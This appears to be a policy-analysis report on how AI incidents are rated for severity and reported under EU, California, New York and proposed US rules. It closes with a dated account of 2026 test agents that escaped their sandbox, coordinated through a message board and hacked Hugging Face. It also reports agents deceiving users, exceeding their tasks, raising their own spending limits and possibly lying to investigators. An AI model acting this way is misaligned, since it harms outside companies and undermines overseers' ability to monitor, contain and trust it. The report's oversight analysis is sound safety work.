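The Torino scale doesn't account for how often impacts happen anyway. Astronomers estimate that impacts of at least *E* megatons occur about 0.03 × E^(−0.8) times a year. For roughly 8 megatons, the likely energy of 2024 YR4, that is 0.0057 a year, or about 4.5% over the almost eight years to December 2032. So even when its estimated impact probability peaked, 2024 YR4 was slightly less likely to hit Earth than some unknown object of at least the same size. Astronomers use the Palermo scale to make this comparison.

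The people running an AI scale could publish provisional ratings and revise them openly, as astronomers do, but they couldn't calculate the ratings the same way. Astronomers with the same observations get nearly the same orbit, but two analysts with the same logs from an AI agent may differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of where its behavior could lead, and nobody knows the background rate.

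### Severity levels for AI

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. To count as AI harm, an event must harm someone or something, or have a reasonable chance of doing so, and must be directly linked to an AI system's behavior. The 2017 crash of a driverless train into a wall in Delhi doesn't qualify, because staff had failed to set the train's brakes after a maintenance check. The 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona does, because the car's model had trouble recognizing jaywalkers as pedestrians.

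The framework also sorts events by how close they came to harm. Suppose a self-driving car misses a red light because of the angle of the sun. If the car injures a pedestrian, the event is a "harm event". If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss, and if the crossing is empty, it is a "harm issue" with no imminent danger. The car makes the same mistake each time, so the label depends on whether someone was crossing and whether they got out of the way.

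Hoffmann and Frase left severity to later work, but an older CSET coding scheme had already included it. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, coders rated 46 of 100 incidents negligible and six severe. The top level, "critical", covers events in which many people were killed or almost killed. Unlike the nuclear scale, which caps the ratings of near misses, this scheme can rate a near miss as high as an event with mass deaths. Readers have to check a separate field to find out which occurred.

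The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate incidents from that database in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It began with ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy, and later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

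*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of a tool that uses a model to rate incident severity. The model first summarized the reports and listed the harms, then separately rated severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. This keeps alarming headlines from influencing the rating, but it also removes any description of how close the event came to something worse. Spot checks suggested that the model's rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about one incident in five, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. The project now says its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

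The Delphi study of 272 experts used a five-level scale adapted from CSET's framework and Mylius's work. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and the table shows four of them.

| Level | People | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant local disruption, such as a city-wide power cut | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
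| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Regional disruption or failure of critical services | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional to national collapse | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Continental to global collapse | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

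A loss of $50 billion has no level on the severity scale used by Saeri and colleagues. They had planned to start level 5 at $10 billion, but they found in a pilot test that some of the risks already cost more than that every year, so they raised the floor to $100 billion and left the gap below it unfilled. They also concede that the harms listed in the same row may not be equally bad, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. This matters because experts had to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, as MIT FutureTech explains in its online version of the results.

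Averages on a scale like this can mislead. Suppose one risk is certain to cause harm at level 3, and another has an even chance of causing harm at level 1 or level 5. Both have an average severity of 3. But the first would cause at most 99 deaths, while the second would cause more than 500,000 on average if its level 5 harm consists of deaths. The study's separate probabilities for level 5 are more useful than its average severity scores, which were 3.49 for each of the top three risks.

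### What companies have to report

A legal threshold is a severity scale with two levels: either a company has to tell the government about an event or it doesn't.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the reporting deadlines in Article 73 as two days for infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. Because the definition depends on results, a single death qualifies, but a malfunction that nearly kills a thousand hospital patients does not if they all recover unharmed.

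Article 73 applies to systems the Act classifies as "high-risk", such as some used in medicine and hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a similar duty, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to meet it. The Code adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the model copies them out itself. It also calls for reporting patterns connected with an incident, such as data on near misses. These provisions come closer to triggering a report without confirmed harm, though a developer could argue that a breach must still lead to one of the harms listed in the Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026.

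California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
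- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause property losses above $1 billion, in a "single incident". That incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

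The deception clause is the only one of the four that doesn't require harm. It doesn't apply during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final one adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. New York's reporting deadline of 72 hours is much shorter than California's. However, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer has *determined* that an incident occurred. If the state applies the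 law that way, a company that takes three weeks to make that determination could report later in New York than in California.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a broader measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, on July 23, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it would cover companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. They would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down the model, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. According to the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the response would scale with the severity of the incident. The bill had not passed by August 6, when Lieu's office published his call for Congress to finish it this year.

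*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* lists five kinds of event that companies would have to report under the bill. Two depend on harm (at least ten deaths, or $100 million in damage). The other three require no harm, which makes the list broader than California's: interference with a shutdown order, a model concealing its abilities or actions from its monitors, and a loss of control. But all five count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the drafters were probably not thinking of an agent that leaves a test and enters another company's systems.

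Some exemption for testing is reasonable because testers provoke bad behavior deliberately, and a company that had to report every instance might test less. California's exemption is narrower than the federal bill's, and the difference could determine whether a company has to report an incident. Suppose a company is measuring how well an agent writes attack code, and the agent secretly disables the program that monitors it. Nobody designed the test to elicit deception, so under SB 53 the company might have to report the incident if it also showed a higher catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, the company would have a strong argument that it didn't have to, because the incident happened during structured testing.

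### Four questions for any scale

The table shows whether each rule requires harm, includes probability, adds related events together, and distinguishes a disaster from a catastrophe for civilization.

| Scale or law | Harm required? | Probability included? | Related events added? | Civilizational catastrophe separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear scale | No, but capped at 3 without harm or damage | Only through lost safeguards | Sometimes, as at Fukushima | No |
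| Torino scale | No | Yes | No | Yes, level 10 |
| Older CSET levels | No, near harm counts equally | No | No general rule | No |
| MIT tracker | Yes, above the lowest level | No | No | No |
| Delphi scale | No, experts forecast future harm | Yes, for each level | Unclear | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Mostly | No | Code asks for patterns | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, except for deception | Only in judging risk | No, "single incident" | No |
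| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | For deaths and damage only | No | No stated rule | No |

Simple rules about harm are useful because outsiders can check them. Hoffmann and Frase found that people agree most about tangible harm, especially death. Less tangible harm is harder to settle. In one of their cases, an automatic camera at a Scottish soccer match kept following the referee's bald head instead of the ball, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that harmed anyone.

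Harm-based rules are also hard to manipulate. If a company had to report every event with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to disaster, its own staff would estimate the chance, and they could keep it below the threshold by comparing the event with ordinary software faults. An activist who wanted the opposite result could compare it with an epidemic. Neither can easily change the number of deaths. A company can still dispute whether its model caused them, but the dispute is then about a definite event. Companies are also entitled to know in advance what a rule is if they can be fined for breaking it.

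One objection to a harm-based rule is that harm is often confirmed too late, or occurs where the developer can't see it. If someone gets help from a model in making a weapon, the developer may have the conversation in its logs but never learn what the person did next. Gomez and colleagues point to the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox is reportable even if the patient recovers. They propose a similar short list for AI: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control. This keeps most of the advantages of a harm-based rule, because investigators can check whether weights were stolen without estimating how they will be used. "Loss of control" is vaguer and would need a definition that engineers could test.

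The OECD has proposed the term "serious AI hazard" for the worst events that could plausibly cause harm but haven't. A law could require reports of these hazards, but people would again argue over which comparison cases show that harm is plausible. It seems better to list specific events, as the health rules do, and accept that the list will miss some new kinds of failure.

Few of the rules for AI include probability, which is defensible while estimates differ so much. A substitute, based on the nuclear scale, is to count the safeguards that failed and those that remained. After an agent gets out of a test, investigators can establish whether it got past a deliberate restriction, whether another barrier stood between it and serious harm, and whether anyone noticed in time. These findings don't give a probability, but they distinguish an escape that three more barriers would have contained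 from one that ended because the agent had finished its task. An AI scale that used this method should report the result next to the harm rating instead of merging the two, which would avoid the need for a cap.

Counting rules can decide whether an event is reportable at all. Suppose an agent breaks into 40 companies without human oversight and does $50 million of damage to each. If the break-ins count as one incident, the total of $2 billion is well over California's threshold, but if they count as 40, none reaches it. The developer might then have nothing to report, provided nobody was hurt and the agent deceived only its victims. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem because existing definitions don't specify when repeated failures count as one incident.

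Gomez and colleagues describe rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act that require financial firms to add together computer incidents with the same root cause. The thresholds for a single incident are also far lower than California's, for example 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption, or €100,000 in losses. Grouping by root cause would turn the 40 break-ins into one event. The cause has to be specific, such as a flaw in one model's permissions, because a category as broad as "AI misbehavior" would merge every incident.

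Some harms, such as a chatbot worsening the mental health of a small share of its users every week, have no clear start and can't be counted as separate incidents. A rule that required a report whenever any harm existed would be triggered constantly. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and reporting departures from it, as banks do with fraud losses. For instance, if 7 users in 10,000 usually show warning signs, a rule might require a report when the number reaches 10. But developers hold the data, so they would in effect choose what counts as normal unless regulators agreed on common definitions first.

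A reporting law can treat a disaster and the end of civilization alike with little harm, because a company must report both, but the distinction is much more important for setting priorities. "Catastrophic" begins at 51 deaths or serious injuries in SB 53, at just over a million deaths in the Delphi study and at about 800 million in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Saeri and colleagues note that such tournaments put the chance of a catastrophe, as the tournaments defined it, at only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, but it came from different people and included events hundreds of times smaller.

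A single top level can hide large differences between risks. Suppose two risks each have a 10% chance of reaching level 5. The first would kill 2 million people. The second would usually kill the same number, but in one case out of 100 it would kill all 8 billion. Expected deaths are 200,000 for the first and about 8.2 million for the second, yet both get the same rating. Dividing level 5 at, say, 100 million deaths would separate them, because forecasters would have to state the probability of exceeding that number, which the current scale doesn't require.

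## Severity criteria tested on recorded AI incidents

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado propose criteria meant only to identify incidents that countries have to contain together. Rules for escalating AI incidents can seem sensible but miss the cases they were written for, so the two authors tested their criteria on ten incidents, nine of which are in the AI Incident Database.

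The team started with 27 possible considerations from AI laws, incident databases and fields such as public health and finance. It dropped some, including the intentions of the people involved, which investigators can rarely establish early. It also dropped novelty, on the grounds that other criteria already cover what matters about it. Eight criteria remained, which an assessor applies in order:

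1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how sure is the assessor?
2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of incident, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. Did it cause a recognized kind of harm, and was the harm severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 of 5)?
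6. Do countries need to cooperate to contain it?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a weakness in other systems or countries?

Each incident gets one of three results. *Escalate* means it needs international coordination. An incident qualifies if the answer to the third question is yes, even if no one has been hurt, or if it involves level 4 harm that is spreading across borders. *Alert* means other countries should hear about the incident or may need help, for instance after a revealing near miss. *Discard* means the incident needs no international response, though it may not be trivial.

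For each incident, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. The method resembles tabletop exercises, in which security teams talk through an imaginary emergency.

| Incident | What happened | Result |
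|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's model to speed up spying on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Grok deepfakes | Thousands of users made sexualized images of real people, including minors | Escalate |
| Moltbook exposure | Researchers got into an open database of login keys | Alert |
| Psychological harm from chatbots | About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
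| Agent targeting a programmer | A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a man who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian authorities stopped it, but nobody confirmed that AI was involved | Discard |
| Military targeting | The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| Unreported warning | OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
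| Russian influence campaigns | Military intelligence paid for fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | More than 280 websites fed Kremlin-aligned disinformation to AI models | Escalate |

### Three of the ten cases

The espionage campaign qualified for immediate escalation. The criteria worked best on cases like this one, a single chain of events in which AI had an identifiable part. It is less obvious which immediate trigger applied, since the spies did not build a weapon of mass destruction or steal the model's weights. "Loss of developer control" fits only if it includes customers using a model for something its developer forbids, but that reading would also cover a great deal of ordinary fraud.

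Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into its database in less than three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let a program use an account. Gomez and colleagues rated the incident's realized severity at 2 to 3 and its potential severity, if someone had exploited the tokens, at 4 to 5. A rule based only on realized harm would not have produced an alert, but the near-miss criterion did.

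That potential rating describes how bad the outcome could have been, but not how likely it was. The case for an alert is much stronger if criminals had a 1 in 10 chance of finding the database first than if they had a 1 in 10,000 chance. People also disagree about what counts as a credible worst case. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, had coders flag such cases. Their agreement scored 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An assessor could also have discarded the Moltbook incident at the first question, because leaving a database open is an ordinary human mistake.

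At its peak, the image generator Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour, a rate that would produce a million in about six days. A single image might score 2 or 3, and no immediate trigger applied. The incident qualified for escalation only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess all the images together.

Even then, the result doesn't quite follow from the written rules. Gomez and colleagues rate the images together at severity 4 to 5, but they also say that the incident never reached level 4 in any one category when they compared it with the scale's numerical descriptions. It scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The psychological harm case had the same problem. The researchers judged both cases severe partly because regulators had treated them as severe. That seems right, but an official who followed the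 scale literally would not have rated either case as severe. One partial remedy they suggest is to raise the rating when the victims are especially vulnerable, such as children.

### Four design faults

Gomez and colleagues trace the misses to four faults in how laws and frameworks define reportable incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm even when the harm would occur where the developer can't see it.

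Their own framework has a milder version of this fault. It excluded the alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved and because the accused already knew some toxicology. Assessors can record how confident they are about AI's role, but if weak evidence can end the assessment, they could drop a real case of AI helping with weapons before they reach the trigger written for it.

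Laws and frameworks also judge incidents one at a time, which hides harms that add up across incidents. Computer security analysts already use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, to recognize a campaign from observations that seem minor individually. For AI, the hard part is getting the data. Intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think that developers could not have found the pattern even if they had shared all their records.

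*Untestable legal thresholds* are a problem mainly in the EU's AI Act, which counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. Before a company could detect such breaches automatically, someone would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what breaks each one, and find signs of a breach in the company's data. California's thresholds for casualties and damage are easy to test, but a wide range of harm falls below them. For example, a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could meet neither threshold.

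The last fault is *treating continuing harms as single events*. The chatbot case always meets the criteria for spreading across borders, so an assessor can't use them to decide when to escalate. Gomez and colleagues favor reporting departures from a normal range, but this would need comparable figures to set a common baseline, and companies don't yet measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic has looked for conversations that could leave users less able to think or act for themselves. Anthropic found severe potential for this in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

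These faults are real and fairly easy to verify by reading the laws. The test is weaker evidence of how often they matter. Its ten cases show several ways an incident can be missed, but they can't provide a miss rate because the researchers chose them to cover particular dangers. The two Russian cases also share an entry in the AI Incident Database. The researchers wrote the criteria, applied them and decided which results were correct, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently.

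### Using a language model to rate every incident

People can discuss ten incidents one by one, but the full databases hold thousands, so the MIT tracker uses a language model to rate them. The tracker publishes 30 severity ratings per incident, covering ten categories of harm, each rated for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm the model infers from the description. Mylius explains that the model also writes a short justification for each decision, so people can see where it went wrong.

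The best available check is a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, using the same reports given to the models, and then agreed on consensus ratings. The researchers compared eight models' ratings with that consensus. On harm severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the two reviewers had first agreed with each other.

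That standard is low, because the reviewers' agreement on severity scored only 0.31. The measure, *quadratic weighted kappa*, penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A low score is possible even when two people usually give the same rating. Suppose two reviewers rate the same 100 cases, and each puts 90 at level 1 and 10 at level 2, but they agree on only four of the level 2 ratings. They match on 88 cases, but would match on 82 by chance, so their score is (88 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or 0.33. Of their 88 matches, 84 are harmless cases at level 1, and they agree on only four of the 16 cases that at least one of them considered more serious.

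If the real reviewers disagreed in this way, matching human agreement is not much reassurance about the incidents that matter most. The study has only ten incidents. The researchers improved the instructions for rating legal risk by studying the models' mistakes on those ten, then tested the new instructions on the same incidents, which tends to make the results look better than they would on fresh cases. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. Models also differed in how often they repeated their own ratings when run three times, from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6.

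Most of the tracker's ratings are low. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker on June 10, 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 (78%) were rated negligible (level 1) and ten (0.7%) were rated catastrophic (level 5). Ten financial catastrophes seems high, so a person should check those ratings first. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, only one incident has ever been rated above level 1 for direct environmental damage.

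Statistics built on these ratings are easy to misread. Giudici and colleagues calculate how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity levels, and suggest that the most uneven categories may deserve a closer look. Environmental harm is the most uneven, but a category is also very uneven when nearly every incident in it is negligible. They do warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity.

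A low rating also reflects only the reported harm. The pharmacy agent that raised its own spending limit would probably get a 1 for financial harm, the same as if a clerk's typing error had caused the order. The tracker can help find the worst recorded harms, but it wasn't designed to find the failures most informative about future systems.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate the three reasons an incident count can rise: more reporting, more use of AI and more harm per use. An analyst first defines one kind of harm precisely, then estimates how the total harm and the amount of use changed between two periods. If harm grew faster than use, each use has become more dangerous.

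The main example is American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, the number of entries in which a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The apparent number of harmful conversations rose far more, from 2 to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because two of the new entries described large groups of cases.

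Mengesha and colleagues then made their own estimates from company figures and surveys. Conversations in which people sought this kind of help rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those with a bad response also rose, from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. The researchers call this pattern *mitigating*, but their model gives that label only a 59% probability, mostly because the trends may be too small to distinguish from no change.

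These totals are rough because they are based on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. They also use OpenAI's results on conversations it described as "challenging", which probably makes the number of bad responses too high. The estimates for driverless cars are more reliable because manufacturers must report certain crashes. Recorded crashes in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

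The method fails for cyberattacks, which matter more for judging intrusions by AI agents. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-assisted attacks on large financial firms succeed, but nobody counts the failed attacks. The data on successful attacks also conflict. Annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon show that known breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers declined to say whether the danger had grown.

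Before a harm enters a database, someone has to notice it, connect it with AI, record it and report it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and decide that it fits. If 70% of cases survive each of these six steps, only about 12% reach the database. The losses are uneven. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user is likely to be recorded, but a credit-scoring system that quietly penalizes certain neighborhoods in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be. Databases can also overcount incidents. The OECD's monitor groups news stories within a four-day window, so an incident that stays in the news for longer may be counted several times.

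Companies contribute little to the public record. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) pooled 9,001 incidents from three databases and matched 1,901 of them with securities filings by the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these. Half belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed in its filings, even after the incident. Securities law bases disclosure on what matters to investors, so the omissions aren't necessarily illegal. But they leave the record dependent on journalists and victims, who rarely see what happens in a company's own tests.

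### METR's collection of agent incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* fills part of that gap. It lists 44 cases in which an AI agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR collected them for a report on AI risk in February and March 2026, published that May, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

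METR's severity scale rates *overreach*, how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and *deception*, what it did to hide this. Each has four levels, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. An agent that gets around routine monitoring ranks above one that stays within its task, and one that resists people trying to shut it down ranks higher still. A language model then makes finer distinctions within each level. The scale leaves out financial loss and injury, but it comes much closer than a harm scale to measuring what an incident reveals about future agents.

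Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them if someone had used it. In some incidents, the agent came close to having what it would need to set up a minimal unauthorized copy of itself, but METR judged that keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the agents' observed abilities.

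The incidents METR collected are a poor basis for estimating how often such incidents happen. METR found more than 100 successful cases of cheating in its own tests and kept the ones it considered most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This imbalance probably reflects what each company publishes more than whose agents behave worse. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. The finding that routine monitoring could have caught every case is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because cases that monitoring couldn't catch would be the least likely to be included.

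### False alarms

All this work is much better at finding neglected incidents than exaggerated ones. Gomez and colleagues discarded three cases, but because of AI's role or because military uses were excluded. None of the ten cases tested whether the criteria can identify an alarming AI failure as minor. METR looked for striking cases, and the news reports behind the databases tend to cover dramatic ones. In the MIT pilot, when models got an incident's risk level under the EU's AI Act wrong, 43% of the errors were too high and 57% too low. But that risk level is a legal category, and the figures don't show whether the severity ratings are too high.

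A proper test would give assessors only the early reports of many incidents that seemed serious at first but turned out to be minor. If assessors using the criteria correctly dismissed ten out of ten, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 59 correct dismissals in a row. Even 5% might be too high for a large database. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it, and if nearly all were minor, a 5% rate would mean about 460 unnecessary escalations.

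## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is one of the few AI incidents with a detailed later record to compare with the early reports. OpenAI and outside investigators have dated most of the events, including warnings that reached OpenAI's staff before the attack.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access, but many of them began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already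 using, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They needed less than 13 hours to get from a single process to administrator-level access in several groups of machines. They also copied some private data into public datasets and proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached a release.

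### The warnings OpenAI had

The first signs came during training. On May 12 an agent left a note in an internal software service asking other agents for a file it needed, and others soon left notes there too. By May 26 agents had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

On June 27 a security monitor flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the internal service as a message board and a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

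An analyst who had only the June 27 findings might have thought this reasonable, since nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed and hacking was expected in a hacking test. But each agent had a particular program to attack, and these agents were attacking the network around it. The obvious question was whether they could reach the internet from there. Agents had already done so in May, so anyone who knew about both events would have seen that little prevented the agents from reaching other companies' systems. The many false alarms that security teams receive are a weak excuse here, because the responders had investigated this alarm and found that it was real.

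Heavy use by the agents crashed the internal service on July 4. The next day, a second investigation found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service and created an account to get back in with. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and told the vendor. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

By then the same evaluation had set off two alerts in nine days, and the second investigation had found more serious problems than the first. Suppose that pausing for another week would have cost $500,000 and that an attack on an outside company would have a total cost of $20 million. The pause was worth it if the chance that it would prevent an attack was above 2.5%. An analyst who knew about both alerts would probably have struggled to defend a lower estimate.

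One good test of whether an escape was only an ordinary software fault is to repair the fault and rerun the task, and OpenAI had now done this without intending it as a test. On July 8 agents were back on the internet through weaknesses that the repair hadn't covered. Nobody was watching for that result, and the attack on Hugging Face's servers began three days later.

The people who led the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the June 27 responders had found it again. The useful facts were in separate places, as they were before the September 11 attacks, when the CIA didn't have two of the hijackers put on a watchlist until late August 2001. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

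### What outsiders could conclude, date by date

On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, reached a limited set of internal data and taken several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models, was still checking whether customers' data was affected, and had told the police. It didn't know which model the attacker had used, but guessed that it was either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an unrestricted open one.

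On the day of the announcement, the best comparison class was a cyber intrusion by people using AI tools. Nearly everyone would have assumed that a human had chosen the target, and nothing in the announcement suggested otherwise. An analyst who used that class would also have correctly expected the break-in to turn out larger than first reported. OpenAI had no better explanation when it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had obtained OpenAI's data.

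On July 19, another alert at OpenAI led investigators to credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". It said the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions.

This changed the comparison class, because no human had picked the victim. An analyst could now reasonably conclude that a leading model could attack an outside company in pursuit of a narrow goal, and that OpenAI had taken more than a week to notice, but couldn't yet say whether this was a freak event. Axios pointed out that a day earlier OpenAI had described a different model that escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, so an analyst should already have doubted that such escapes were very rare. The announcement didn't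 mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5, so anyone relying on it would have overrated OpenAI's safeguards.

On July 28, Hugging Face published a report that came to 23 pages when printed (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement. The agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale. That may have been true of outside companies, but in an early August talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also compromised its own infrastructure, gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters by July 19.

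By August 26, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, had spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In July, an outsider could reasonably have imagined a few agents escaping separately, and Cotra, one of the three investigators, had imagined much the same.

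OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the message board made up between about 1% and 12% of the total. Many of the others may simply not have found the board.

The METR investigation has limits that matter when judging how serious the incident was. It mainly covered July 7 to July 13, so it left out the May events and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR reported that nothing important had been removed without disclosure. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators used AI models to read most of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes the investigators as saying they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them.

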